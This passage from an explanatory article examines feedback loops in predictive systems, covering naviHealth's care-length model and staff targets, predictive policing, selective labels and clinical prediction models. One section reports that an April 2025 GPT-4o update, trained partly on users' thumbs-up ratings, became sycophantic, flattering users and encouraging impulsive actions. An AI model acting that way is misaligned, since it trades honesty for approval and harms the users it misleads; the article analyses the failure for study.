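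Company staff had such evidence too. In 2021, employees in at least two states complained in internal messages that physicians were ending coverage for patients staff had marked as not ready, including some who still needed intravenous antibiotics. A supervisor replied that one physician "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". A senior clinical manager later told Ross and Herman that the company did not know of these complaints and trains physicians to read the whole file.

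That left appeals as evidence of error, and managers counted those against staff as well. Lynch recalled a supervisor telling her that her number of appeals was high. Another former case manager said that a supervisor told her to request new records as soon as a patient won an appeal, so that the review could begin again. The company said that a repeat denial can follow a real change, such as the installation of a ramp at the patient's home, or a disagreement with the outside body that decided the appeal. It also said that it asked patients why they had appealed so that it could improve its service.

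Appeals are also slow, so a wrong prediction can look right for a long time. Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder, had a predicted stay of 16.6 days, and her insurer stopped paying on the 17th day. More than a year passed before a judge ruled that the insurer owed her for over three weeks of treatment. This happened in 2019, before the documented targets and at a different insurer that used naviHealth, so it isn't evidence of the targets' effect.

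If naviHealth fed these shortened stays back into its database, they would damage the model too. The company told Ross and Herman that it had built the database over many years from providers' reports, but did not disclose the exact sources, so the following calculation is hypothetical.

Suppose that patients of some type need 20 days on average and the model predicts 17. If case managers hold the average stay to the 1% limit, the records will show 17.17 days, and retraining will raise the prediction to 17.17. The prediction then grows by only 1% per round and takes 17 rounds to reach 20. With a 3% margin it takes six. If the model instead starts too high, at 23 days, patients leave when they are ready, the records show 20, and the first retraining corrects the mistake. The path is self-fulfilling when the prediction is too short and self-correcting when it is too long. Errors that cost the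 insurer money disappear quickly, while errors that cost patients care persist. (Successful appeals and extensions would soften this, because they let some longer stays into the records.)

Pooling the patients also creates a problem with "short stays", which the 2023 target included. These occur when a patient soon returns to hospital or chooses to recover at home. If those days count like any others, a patient who deteriorates and returns to hospital on day 5 of a predicted 17 lets the case manager offset 12 extra days for other patients. Tracking something like unplanned returns to hospital as well would reveal this, provided that nobody's job depended on that measure.

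### The company's reply and the lawsuit

UnitedHealth told Ross and Herman that naviHealth neither used a tool to deny care nor gave staff incentives to do so. Its spokesperson described the 1% target as one of several measures, and said that missing it led supervisors to look at the reasons but did not affect any individual patient's care. UnitedHealth Group's later *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) states that case managers, whom it calls care coordinators, may approve care but not deny it. According to the memorandum, only physicians deny care, and they apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on nH Predict. It says care coordinators use the tool to help set patients' review dates, but decide the final schedule using their own clinical judgment.

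This reply could be accurate and the target could still have shortened stays, because a physician who never looks at the prediction still receives the cases that coordinators refer, on dates that the tool helped to set. naviHealth has about 2,000 coordinators and 122 of these physicians. UnitedHealth Group argued that the coordinators' performance measures were irrelevant because coordinators do not issue denials. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota disagreed. Its *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) called documents about the measures "directly relevant" and required the company to hand over performance and disciplinary records going back to November 2017, along with documents from the company's internal AI Review Board. The ruling decides what the patients' lawyers may see and does not establish that the target changed any decision.

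The lawsuit, known as *Lokken* after one of the patients, began in November 2023. In its *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), the US District Court for the District of Minnesota dismissed five of the seven claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. The claims for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith remain. Both depend on a value UnitedHealth stated in its insurance documents, that clinical staff and physicians make the decisions about care. The court had to treat the patients' allegations as true at that stage, so its account of the events is not a finding of fact.

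The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's 2026 discovery order deferred deciding whether nH Predict determines coverage. It also cited a Senate investigation's finding that UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-hospital care more than doubled after the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. Because UnitedHealth introduced a new reviewer and a new tool at the same time, the increase cannot show how much either contributed, let alone what effect the later staff targets had.

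*Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026), issued in May 2026, set a deadline of 31 December 2026 for asking the court to let the case proceed for all affected patients, and a trial-ready date of about 6 December 2027. Those dates may change, because the court's *Scheduling Order* (2026), entered on 1 September, postponed an expert deadline and told the parties to propose changes to the others. Three days later, UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) denied the allegations about the 1% target and pointed out that the court had not certified a class. The company denied the complaint's whole paragraph about the target, which also alleges intent and dismissals, so the filing does not show which parts it disputes. Its spokesperson had acknowledged in 2023 that a 1% target existed.

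### Why 90% is not an error rate

The patients' *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) begins by alleging that UnitedHealth knew its model had a 90% error rate. Headlines such as Ars Technica's *UnitedHealth uses AI model with 90% error rate to deny care, lawsuit alleges* (2023) made the figure widely known. Further on, the complaint bases the figure on an allegation that patients who appeal win more than 90% of the time. The patients allege this "upon information and belief", meaning they believe it but do not claim direct knowledge. UnitedHealth denies the allegation and says the figure appears to describe the whole Medicare Advantage market.

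Even if the 90% is right, it covers only denials that somebody appealed. The complaint's estimate that roughly 0.2% of patients appeal comes from a study of a different kind of insurance, the plans sold on the Affordable Care Act marketplaces. If both numbers are right, 10,000 denials would lead to 20 appeals and 18 reversals. Nobody would have reviewed the other 9,980, so the overall error rate could be anywhere from 0.18%, if all of those were correct, to 99.98%, if all of them were wrong.

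Appealed denials are also unlikely to be typical of all denials. People with strong cases have more reason to appeal, which would raise the reversal rate above the true error rate. But some of the people with the strongest cases are too ill to appeal, or die first, which would lower it. A reversal doesn't necessarily mean the model was wrong. An appeal tests whether the patient met Medicare's criteria, and a prediction of average stay could be accurate even when a physician wrongly ends one patient's coverage.

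If nine in ten appeals succeed, as alleged, an insurer has good reason to examine a random sample of the denials that nobody contested. A low number of appeals would not show that those denials were correct, especially if managers were trying to reduce appeals.

### How thumbs-up data changed GPT-4o

OpenAI had a similar problem with a measure it used on a model. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it on 28 April. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened.

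OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which several reward signals rate the model's answers and training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a better one. OpenAI's early assessment was that this signal and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

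Harmless changes can add up to a harmful one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a candid answer gets 8 from the main signal and 5 from users, while a flattering answer gets 6 from the main signal and 9 from users.

| Weight on main signal | Weight on users' ratings | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 7.4 | 6.6 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 7.1 | 6.9 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 6.8 | 7.2 |

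After one change moves the weights from the first row to the second, training still favours candour. A second change of the same size reverses the order, and training then pushes the model towards flattery. Testing either change separately would have shown no problem.

OpenAI tested the update before release, and the results looked good both in its standard evaluations and in an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new model. But OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, among other things. OpenAI was therefore checking the model partly with the kind of data it had just used to train the model, and a model that had learned to win approval could be expected to do well.

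OpenAI's published principles for model behaviour, the Model Spec, already discouraged sycophancy, but none of the evaluations used to approve releases measured it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though their concern was mostly about tone and style and none of them named sycophancy. OpenAI released the model anyway because its metrics were good, and later called this the wrong decision.

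OpenAI then changed its rules for releasing models. It had used evaluations of problems such as hallucination and deception mostly to track progress, and they did not by themselves block a release. It said that these problems, and problems with reliability or personality, would now be reasons to block a release, even if the evidence came from proxy measures or testers' impressions and the A/B test looked good. It also began adding sycophancy tests to the release process and planned an early trial for users willing to give direct feedback. It promised to announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations. OpenAI published these changes within days of the withdrawal, so its post contains no evidence of how well they work.

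### Rules for targets and training data

naviHealth's target put pressure on people to match a prediction, while OpenAI's feedback signal trained a model to match people's approval. The evidence differs in quality, since OpenAI was admitting its own mistake, whereas UnitedHealth disputes much of what former employees and patients say about naviHealth. Still, in each account somebody with relevant experience noticed a problem that the main figures missed, and the organisation gave the figures more weight.

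The two also differ in how easily the organisation can undo the change. OpenAI restored the previous model in about 24 hours. An organisation can delete a staff target just as quickly, but it can't bring back the people who left because of it, or go back and make the requests for extra days that case managers learned not to make. The records from those years also remain, and they don't show whether a patient recovered on time or the payment ran out.

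An office should never score staff on agreement with the system. Such a score is easy to recognise when it is labelled "adherence", but harder to recognise when it looks like a target for efficiency or length of stay. A manager can test any target by imagining an employee who is always right. If that employee would miss the target whenever the system was wrong, the target rewards agreement. A target for *dis*agreement also fails this test, because the employee would miss it whenever the system was right.

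For this reason, the claims office manager should not judge investigators by how often they confirm an error that the score predicted. Their hit rate is nearly as bad a measure, because it depends on the claims they get, which the score determines. The manager can use the hit rate to plan work, but should judge investigators on whether a colleague who re-examines the same file without seeing the score reaches the same finding.

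The provider should not receive every measure either. It will reasonably want the most carefully checked claims for training, since they are the best data, but if it gets all of them, the office will have none left for an independent test of the next version. The same problem arises if the provider trains on investigators' approvals and the office then cites a high approval rate as proof of quality.

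A serious objection to keeping measures out of targets is that people ignore figures with no consequences. When OpenAI's testers raised their concern, there was no rule for what should happen next. But the consequence can fall on the organisation instead of on individual staff. The claims office could decide in advance that if the average correction falls by a fifth, or one group's share of checks rises by ten percentage points, the manager must explain why to someone outside the team before the provider may retrain the model. An investigator gains little by manipulating these figures, but the manager might gain something, so someone other than the manager should collect them.

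## Checking cases the system did not select

Almost every figure the claims office collects comes from claims its investigators have opened, and the model's score determines which claims they open. Suppose the model scores self-employed people's claims too low. Investigators seldom open these claims, so they record few errors among them, and the next training data contain hardly any evidence that the scores were too low. If the provider also treats unchecked claims as correct, self-employed people's claims will look almost free of errors, and retraining will lower their scores further.

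Researchers use the term "selective labels" for outcomes that an organisation knows only for the cases that the system or its users chose to examine. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) credits Lakkaraju and colleagues with formalising the problem for machine learning in 2017, and notes that medicine has long studied a closely related problem, verification bias. If doctors send only some patients for the definitive examination, those patients give a misleading picture of a cheaper test's accuracy. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives the example of bail, where courts use risk scores to predict whether a defendant will miss a hearing or commit another crime. When a judge detains someone before trial, nobody finds out what that person would have done if released. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) adds the same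 restriction to the theory of retraining.

Collecting more data on the cases the system selects does not show how many errors are in the rest. *Hidden Tails* (2026) explains that, when estimating extreme losses, selected outcomes are compatible with a range of true risks. The claims office finds 300 errors a month in the claims it opens and leaves 19,000 claims unopened, so its records are compatible with any total from 300 to 19,300 errors.

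### The urn model

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, use an urn of coloured balls to model how selective labels affect a forecast over time. In their model, a police precinct has one officer and two areas, A and B. The urn starts with a red ball for each recorded incident in A and a black ball for each one in B.

1. Each day the officer draws a ball, puts it back, and patrols the area of that colour.
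2. The officer discovers an incident there with a probability equal to the area's true crime rate.
3. If the officer discovers one, another ball of the same colour goes into the urn. Otherwise the urn stays as it was.

The share of red balls is therefore both the forecast for A and A's share of the patrols. Ideally, each area's share of patrols would match its share of the crime.

If both areas have the same crime rate, patrols should split evenly, but the split settles at a random value drawn from a beta distribution whose parameters are the starting numbers of red and black balls. With one ball of each colour, every long-run split is equally likely. With ten of each, A usually ends up with between 30% and 70% of the patrols. With 60 red and 40 black, A ends up with about 60%, so a chance imbalance in the old records becomes permanent. The crime rate affects only how fast the urn fills.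 If A gets 70% of the patrols, it also supplies about 70% of the new incidents, so the forecast looks correct.

Now suppose the crime rate is 10% in A and 11% in B, so that B should get 52% of the patrols. If the urn starts evenly filled, about 52% of the new balls are black at first. This raises the share of black balls in the urn, so the officer goes to B more often, and the share of black balls among the new ones rises further. The odds that the next new ball is black are always 1.1 times the current odds in favour of B, so in the long run all patrols go to B.

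Because the rates are so close, records that started with 100 incidents in each area would typically have to grow to about 300,000 incidents before B got even two thirds of the patrols. Real systems speed this up by discarding old records. PredPol, a program that forecasts where crimes will occur from the type, place and time of past ones, trains only on recent data. Ensign and colleagues imitated this by giving each ball a 1% chance of disappearing every day. They took starting counts and estimated drug use from two districts of Oakland, California, where the busier district should have received 56.7% of the patrols. In their simulations of 1,000 days, it ended up with nearly all of them.

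Residents also report crimes, and their reports come from both areas wherever the officer goes. Let $w$ be the weight that the system gives to residents' reports, $1-w$ the weight it gives to the officer's discoveries, and $x$ the share of patrols in B. If the true crime rates are $\lambda_A$ and $\lambda_B$, and residents report at those rates, the average daily additions are:

$$A:\ \lambda_A\,[\,w + (1-w)(1-x)\,] \qquad B:\ \lambda_B\,[\,w + (1-w)\,x\,]$$

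The urn settles when B's share of the additions equals $x$. Solving for $x$ gives B's long-run share of the patrols:

| Weight on residents' reports | Rates of 10% and 11% | Rates of 10% and 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 62% | 91% |
| 0.5 | 54% | 73% |
| 1 (the correct share) | 52% | 67% |

Reports add red balls even when the officer is in B, so A keeps some patrols. But B gets too many patrols as long as the officer's own discoveries count at all. When both reports and discoveries count, the excess is larger in the right-hand column, where the areas differ more. Ensign and colleagues point out that such differences are the reason for using forecasts.

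Their correction changes the data that go into the system. After discovering an incident, the officer draws a second ball and records the incident only if its colour differs from the first ball's. If 90% of patrols go to A, the officer discards 90% of the incidents discovered there and 10% of those discovered in B. A then contributes $0.9 \times 0.1 \times \lambda_A$ to the records and B contributes $0.1 \times 0.9 \times \lambda_B$. The patrol shares cancel out, so the two contributions have the same ratio as the true crime rates. None of the residents' reports need to be discarded, so they count in full for the area that the officer did not visit.

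The correction doesn't require access to the model, so an organisation that buys its system from a provider can still use it. Ensign and colleagues also tested it on PredPol's algorithm in year-long simulations. The corrected forecasts were noisy but moved around the right split, while the uncorrected ones varied wildly from run to run and did not approach it. The method discards a lot of data. If patrols are divided 90:10 between two areas with equal crime rates, it keeps only 18% of discovered incidents. It also assumes that discoveries and reports both follow the true crime rate, and Ensign and colleagues warn that it might fail if they don't.

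### Evidence from policing

*To predict and serve?* (Lum and Isaac, 2016) tested PredPol's published algorithm on Oakland's records of drug crime. Police had made about 200 times as many drug arrests in two largely non-white, low-income areas as elsewhere, although a national health survey suggested that drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city. Using the police records, the algorithm would have targeted Black people at roughly twice the rate of white people. This disparity came from the existing records and involved no feedback. To test for a feedback loop, Lum and Isaac assumed that police would find 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and added those crimes to the next day's data. The gap in predicted crime between targeted and untargeted places then grew.

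Critics objected that PredPol does not forecast drug crime and that people don't always take drugs where they live. In *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, published by the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, Lum replied that drug crime was useful because the survey provided an independent comparison, and that the feedback result does not depend on the survey being right. The result does depend on the assumption that patrols uncover 20% more crime, which the simulation cannot test.

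The Los Angeles police tested the same forecasting method in a randomised trial in three divisions between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day, officers received a map of 20 boxes, each 500 feet square, to patrol when they had time. The map came from either the software or a human analyst, chosen at random, and the officers did not know which. In *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018) found no significant difference between software days and analyst days in the ethnic make-up of arrests (p = 0.70) or in total arrests in the divisions. Inside the boxes, there were roughly twice as many arrests on software days (208 compared with 102 in one division), but the software's boxes also had more reported crime. Arrests per crime on software days were about the same as on analyst days in two divisions and lower in the third.

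This is good evidence that the software did not make arrests noticeably more skewed than the analysts' maps did, but it can't show that either set of arrests was fair. The trial did not measure stops or searches that ended without an arrest. Because the two kinds of day were mixed at random, the software and the analysts would both have had access to any records that earlier patrols created, so a loop that built up over months would have affected both. The forecasts also used burglaries and car crime, which victims mostly report themselves, so the urn model would predict a weaker loop than for drug crime. The Markup's *Does Predictive Police Technology Contribute to Bias* (2020) notes that Brantingham and Mohler founded PredPol.

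Jabri's *Algorithmic Policing* (2023), a later study of PredPol in ordinary use, comes closer to measuring the feedback loop itself. It examined an unnamed US jurisdiction of over a million people that added two types of burglary to its forecasts in November 2019. PredPol kept generating boxes by the old method without sending them to the police, so the study could compare boxes that officers received with similar ones that they didn't. According to the paper's 2021 version, sending boxes to officers reduced serious property and violent crime by about 3 incidents per 1,000 boxes, or nearly 30%. It also increased calls reporting gunshots by about 0.5 per 1,000 boxes, which was roughly equal to the average rate.

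PredPol used gunshot calls and most of those serious crimes as inputs, so the calls made a patrolled box look more dangerous afterwards, while the drop in crime made it look safer. The drop was several times larger, so the loop in that jurisdiction was probably self-defeating overall. Jabri concludes that the direction of the feedback depends on which crimes go into the forecast. Jabri also found that racial disparities in arrests for serious violent crime grew, because arrests of white people fell and arrests of Black people did not. The data did not record where officers actually went.

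Broader studies reveal less about causes. The Markup (2021) analysed 5.9 million PredPol predictions for 38 US jurisdictions and found that they fell most heavily on neighbourhoods with more Black, Latino and poor residents. The analysis had no independent measure of crime, so it cannot show how far the predictions were wrong. In the 11 departments that supplied arrest data, arrests in the predicted places were no more common on days with a prediction than on other days. *AI Adoption in U.S. Police Departments* (Han and Oh, 2025) found that predictive policing and similar analytical tools were associated with 9.1% fewer arrests and a smaller Black share of arrests across 3,270 departments. But departments chose whether to adopt these tools, and those that did may have been changing in other ways.

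Removing the software would not necessarily remove the feedback loop. Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, simulated 300 days of patrols in Baltimore and found that traditional hot-spot policing, which sends officers to places with many recent crimes, also produced feedback. The predictive software, PredPol, was fairer on average over that period, but its bias grew faster. In some settings, both methods drifted towards over-policing white neighbourhoods, so a department can't assume it knows which neighbourhoods its own loop will lead it to over-police.

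### What random checks cost

In the urn model, every area has some chance of a patrol as long as one ball of its colour remains. The claims office uses a strict cut-off, so claims below it have no chance of being checked. No correction can recover the missing results, so the office has to check some of those claims.

Suppose the office moves 200 of its 1,000 monthly checks from the bottom of the score's list to claims drawn at random. If the score ranks claims sensibly, the lowest 200 have a hit rate no higher than the list's 30% average, so they contain at most 60 errors. At an error rate of 5%, the random checks find about 10, so the office finds at most about 50 fewer errors a month, a sixth of its total.

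In return, it learns its true error rate. In 19 cases out of 20, a random sample of $n$ claims gives an estimate within this distance of the true rate $p$:

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With 200 randomly checked claims and an error rate of 5%, the margin of error is 3 percentage points, so after one month the office can say only that there are between 400 and 1,600 errors a month. After a year and 2,400 random checks, the margin falls to 0.9 points, which narrows the range to between about 820 and 1,180 errors a month.

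Random checks can reveal unequal treatment sooner if it is severe. In the earlier example, the office found 64% of group A's errors after an update but only 8% of group B's. With 100 random checks on each group every month, the office could establish within three months that it was finding between about 5% and 16% of B's errors and more than 40% of A's. Even after a year, though, it could not reliably distinguish an error rate of 5% in one group from 6% in the other.

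A computer should draw the random claims, and staff should not be able to swap a tedious one for another. Investigators should not see the score or know which claims are random, or they may read those files less closely. The manager should also expect the team's overall hit rate to fall from 30% to about 25%. If the old target stays, investigators will have a reason to resent the random claims or to look for trivial slips in them.

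### Weighting and independent sources

The office can combine both kinds of check by weighting each finding by the inverse of the claim's chance of selection. Survey statisticians call this the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, and Ensign and colleagues describe their own correction as a variant of it. Suppose investigators check the 800 highest-scoring claims and 200 chosen at random from the other 19,200. An error in the top 800 counts once because those claims were certain to be checked, and an error in the random sample counts 96 times because each of the other claims had a 1 in 96 chance of being checked. If investigators find 250 errors in the top 800 and 8 in the random sample, the estimated total number of errors is $250 + 8 \times 96 = 1{,}018$.

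However, the estimate is noisy, since one more error in the random sample would have added 96 to it. The office can reduce this noise by checking claims just below the cut-off more often than those at the bottom, since errors are probably more common there. *Hidden Tails* ranks further outcomes by how much uncertainty each would remove for its cost, which is a sensible way to divide a small budget. The office must give every claim a nonzero chance of selection and record that chance.

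Weighting past records is riskier because nobody set the chances of selection in advance. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) requires two conditions for a precise estimate. Every kind of case must have had some chance of selection, and among cases that look alike on file, selection must not depend on the outcome. An investigator who opened a claim because the claimant sounded nervous on the phone broke the second condition, since the file does not mention the call.

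Rebalancing the data by group without knowing these chances can make things worse. Barman and Barman (2026), in *Unmasking Algorithmic Bias in Predictive Policing*, replaced 30% of Baltimore's training incidents with synthetic ones divided equally among racial groups. Before the change, simulated patrols detected 3.4% of incidents assigned to Black residents and 6.7% of those assigned to white residents. Afterwards the figures were 4.9% and 1.6%, reversing the disparity. The paper's results for the same city and year differ enormously between experiments, so these figures illustrate the danger without reliably measuring its size.

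An independent source of outcomes, such as the health survey in Oakland, does not depend on which cases the system selected. The claims office could compare claims with employers' payroll records, or ask a random sample of claimants whether they were paid correctly. Such sources cost money and have gaps. Payroll records don't show who lives in a household, and claimants are more likely to mention an underpayment than an overpayment. Semsar and colleagues describe a simulation of Bogotá by Akpinar and colleagues in which forecasts based on victims' reports predicted too few hot spots in districts where victims rarely went to the police. An office that relied on complaints would likewise overlook people who don't complain.

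### The burden on people with correct claims

About 190 of the 200 random checks each month would be on people whose claims are correct. But at least 140 of the 200 checks they replace were on correct claims too, so the number of people checked needlessly rises from 700 to at most about 750. The random checks are also spread evenly, because every claim has the same 1% chance of getting one. Someone who claims every month has about an 11% chance of at least one random check in a year.

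The office can make these checks much lighter than ordinary ones. It can pay the claim on time, read the file at a desk, and contact the claimant only if something looks wrong. It should also exclude random checks from the history used to calculate the score, or people picked by chance will become more likely to be checked again. Some claimants benefit, because an investigator would otherwise have had no chance to notice that someone with a low score was being underpaid.

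These arguments are weaker where an examination does serious harm. Lum and Isaac cite links between heavy policing and worse mental and physical health, and The Markup cites a 2019 study in which boys whom police stopped more often later reported more delinquent behaviour. Stopping people at random to improve a dataset would be hard to defend, and a survey of crime victims is a better source. Bail is harder still because no survey can show what detained defendants would have done if released. A court can learn this only by releasing some of them, which puts other people at risk. If the court won't take that risk, it has to work with a range of possible error rates and admit how wide the range is.

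## Measuring outcomes that predictions have changed

Unlike a court that has detained a defendant, a hospital usually observes the outcome its model predicted, but that outcome may depend on how staff responded to the prediction. If a patient stays well after a warning, either the warning was a false alarm or the staff who acted on it prevented the harm, and the hospital records the same outcome in both cases. Random checks of unselected cases fill in missing outcomes, but they don't solve this problem, because the prediction has changed the outcomes themselves.

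### Two intensive-care examples

*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a prognosis that comes true because doctors believe it, and a warning that looks wrong because doctors act on it. The paper offers both as illustrations and does not report observed data for them.

In ECMO, a machine oxygenates a patient's blood outside the body. The treatment is scarce and has serious complications, so a hospital offers it only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. A model built on records from 2015 to 2020 predicts a 9% chance of survival for a patient with severe lung failure who has had a stem-cell transplant. From 2020 to 2025, doctors therefore withhold ECMO from such patients, who die. When the developers recalibrate the model on the new records, it predicts a 0% chance of survival for such patients from 2025 to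 2030.

Suppose that 100 of these patients would all have received ECMO under the old practice, and that nobody in their condition survives without it. Nine of them die because of the rule, and the other 91 would have died anyway. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* calls a prophecy "transformative" if it changes the outcome, as it did for the nine, and "operative" if it changes only how the outcome came about, as it did for the 91. The hospital can't tell the two groups apart from its records, which show only 100 deaths. If better machines had raised survival with ECMO to 20%, the records would still show 0%, and the hospital would go on refusing ECMO to patients who now qualified for it under the hospital's own rule.

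In the other example, a model forecasts whether ward patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, will develop dangerously low blood pressure within six hours. When the forecast risk is high, staff give fluids and hydrocortisone, the blood pressure holds, and the forecast looks wrong. Suppose that 100 patients each have a forecast of 40%, which would be correct if nobody acted, and that treatment prevents half of the cases. The records show 20 cases, so the model seems to have forecast twice the actual risk. After retraining, it forecasts 20% for similar patients. If staff act only on forecasts above 30%, they stop treating these patients, 40 of every 100 deteriorate, and the forecast keeps alternating between 20% and 40% with each retraining, much as in the payslip example.

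Repeated retraining can also produce a stable score that leads to undertreatment. In *Holdouts set for safe predictive model updating*, Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022) imagine someone whose risk of a heart attack or stroke is 50% without treatment and 10% with full treatment. If doctors treat in proportion to the score, it might settle at 30%. The score would then accurately predict the person's risk under treatment, but would prompt milder treatment than an untreated risk of 50% warrants.

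The usual advice on maintaining models can make this worse. *Sustainable deployment of clinical prediction tools* (Davis, Embí and Matheny, 2024) recommends, among other measures, software that monitors a model's accuracy and triggers an update when it drops. On the sepsis ward, such software would remove the warnings because the treatment they prompted had succeeded. Freezing the model doesn't solve the problem either. *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models* (Jenkins, Martin and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of EuroSCORE, a heart-surgery model that soon became outdated because patients' outcomes improved so fast.

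### How an accurate model can do harm

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) proves that a model can harm patients while its accuracy stays the same or improves. The paper measures accuracy by the AUC, the chance that the model gives a higher score to a random patient who has the outcome than to a random one who doesn't. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

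In one hypothetical example, a hospital gives radiotherapy to everyone with end-stage cancer and wants to spare some patients the side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour grows, then treats only the patients with the best prognosis, whose tumours grow slowly. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital is now treating the wrong patients.

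Suppose, using invented numbers, that half the patients have each kind of tumour. Under the old practice, 60% of patients with slow tumours and 40% of those with fast tumours survive six months. Radiotherapy makes no difference to the slow group, but without it only 20% of the fast group survive. The new policy causes 20 extra deaths within six months for every 100 patients with fast tumours. Yet the model's AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71, because the two groups' survival rates are now further apart, which makes survival easier to predict.

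The reverse can also happen. If nobody had preventive treatment before and doctors now treat high-risk patients successfully, those patients' outcomes become more like everyone else's and the AUC falls. A hospital that judged the model by its AUC might withdraw it for this reason. Van Amsterdam and colleagues work out what a change in AUC means in each situation:

| Whom staff now treat | Earlier practice | AUC rises | AUC falls |
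|---|---|---|---|
| Patients likely to do well | Treat everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients likely to do well | Treat no one | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at high risk | Treat everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at high risk | Treat no one | Harm | Benefit |

The table holds only under strict assumptions: the model uses one yes-or-no feature, the hospital treated all patients the same way before it had the model, and the mix of patients hasn't changed. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend using it only to evaluate a model that has already been deployed without a proper trial. Most hospitals treated some patients and not others before they had a model, so a rise or fall in AUC there doesn't show whether patients benefited.

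They also show, more surprisingly, that under the same assumptions, a model whose predicted risks match observed outcomes both before and after deployment has made no difference to patients. Either staff treat everyone as they did before, or they have changed treatment only where it has no effect. A hospital should therefore worry if a system meant to prevent harm stays perfectly calibrated. Successful treatment may have caused some of the calibration loss that Kopanitsa observed in four unchanged clinical systems.

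### Studies of retraining and live use

Akhil Vaid and colleagues simulated what happens when hospitals retrain models on patients whose care the models have influenced. They used records of 130,000 critical care admissions at two US health systems, and models that predicted death or acute kidney injury within five days of admission. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) reports the results as losses of specificity, the share of patients without the outcome whom a model correctly leaves unflagged:

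- A mortality model lost 9% to 39% of its specificity after a single retraining.
- A new mortality model lost 8% to 15% when the hospital had already been using a kidney-injury model.
- When the hospital used both models at once, each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%.

The second result means that a hospital can spoil the training data for a model it hasn't built yet. Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?* explains that a model that helps prevent a complication such as sepsis also prevents some of the deaths that would have followed, which weakens the link between early signs and death in the records. The study used data from real patients but simulated the effect of the predictions on their care, so the size of the losses depends on how the simulated staff responded.

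Retraining works much better when nobody acts on the predictions. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* replayed six years of emergency department records. A model trained once had an average AUC of 0.875, compared with 0.893 when it was retrained every six months. This is weak evidence for regularly updating a system that changes what staff do.

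Reports from live use are hard to interpret for the same reason. *Development and validation of a machine learning model* describes three weeks' use of a sepsis model in five hospitals, during which 98 of 1,896 patients had sepsis. The model flagged 91% of them and did not flag 94% of the others, about the same accuracy as before deployment. But the model would also stay this accurate if staff ignored its warnings, or if treatment came too late to affect whether a patient met the definition of sepsis.

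*Role of Artificial Intelligence in Critical Care Medicine* describes a study by Boussina and colleagues that tracked deaths, a much better measure of benefit than predictive accuracy. Hospital deaths from sepsis fell by 1.9 percentage points after an emergency department introduced a model that alerts nurses. But van Amsterdam and colleagues warn that a before-and-after comparison also includes the effects of anything else that changed at the time.

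### Which accuracy figures still inform

In *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) simulated staff acting on the alerts of a published hospital model. If a flagged patient had received no treatment, they added one with a certain probability. If that patient had come to harm, they erased the harm with another probability. As both probabilities approached 1, the AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.24, although the model's predictions did not change. The final AUC was far worse than guessing because treatment had removed the harm among patients with high scores and left it among those with low scores.

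One standard measure escapes the problem. In this invented example, 100 of 1,000 patients trigger an alert, and staff who act on the alerts prevent 30 of the 40 deteriorations that would have followed:

| | Nobody acts | Staff act |
|---|---|---|
| Deteriorations among the 100 with an alert | 40 | 10 |
| Deteriorations among the 900 without one | 18 | 18 |
| Alerts followed by deterioration (positive predictive value) | 40% | 10% |
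| Deteriorations that had an alert (sensitivity) | 69% | 36% |
| Patients staying well who had no alert (specificity) | 94% | 91% |
| Patients without an alert who stay well (negative predictive value) | 98% | 98% |

Ansari and colleagues show that the negative predictive value is unaffected as long as the model influences care only through its alerts. The hospital can therefore use it to check whether the model has started to miss patients. A fall from 98% to 96% would double the number of missed patients from 18 to 36. The measure becomes unreliable if staff pay less attention to patients without an alert, because the absence of an alert then affects care too.

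Another approach is to judge the model only on untreated patients. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) points out that these are mostly patients with low predicted risk, so their average results can trigger false alarms about the model. Comparing patients at the same predicted risk can work if treated and untreated patients at that risk are alike or the difference between them stays constant. But if staff trust the model enough to treat nearly everyone with a high score, few untreated high-scoring patients remain for the comparison.

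### Sepsis models and clinicians' suspicion

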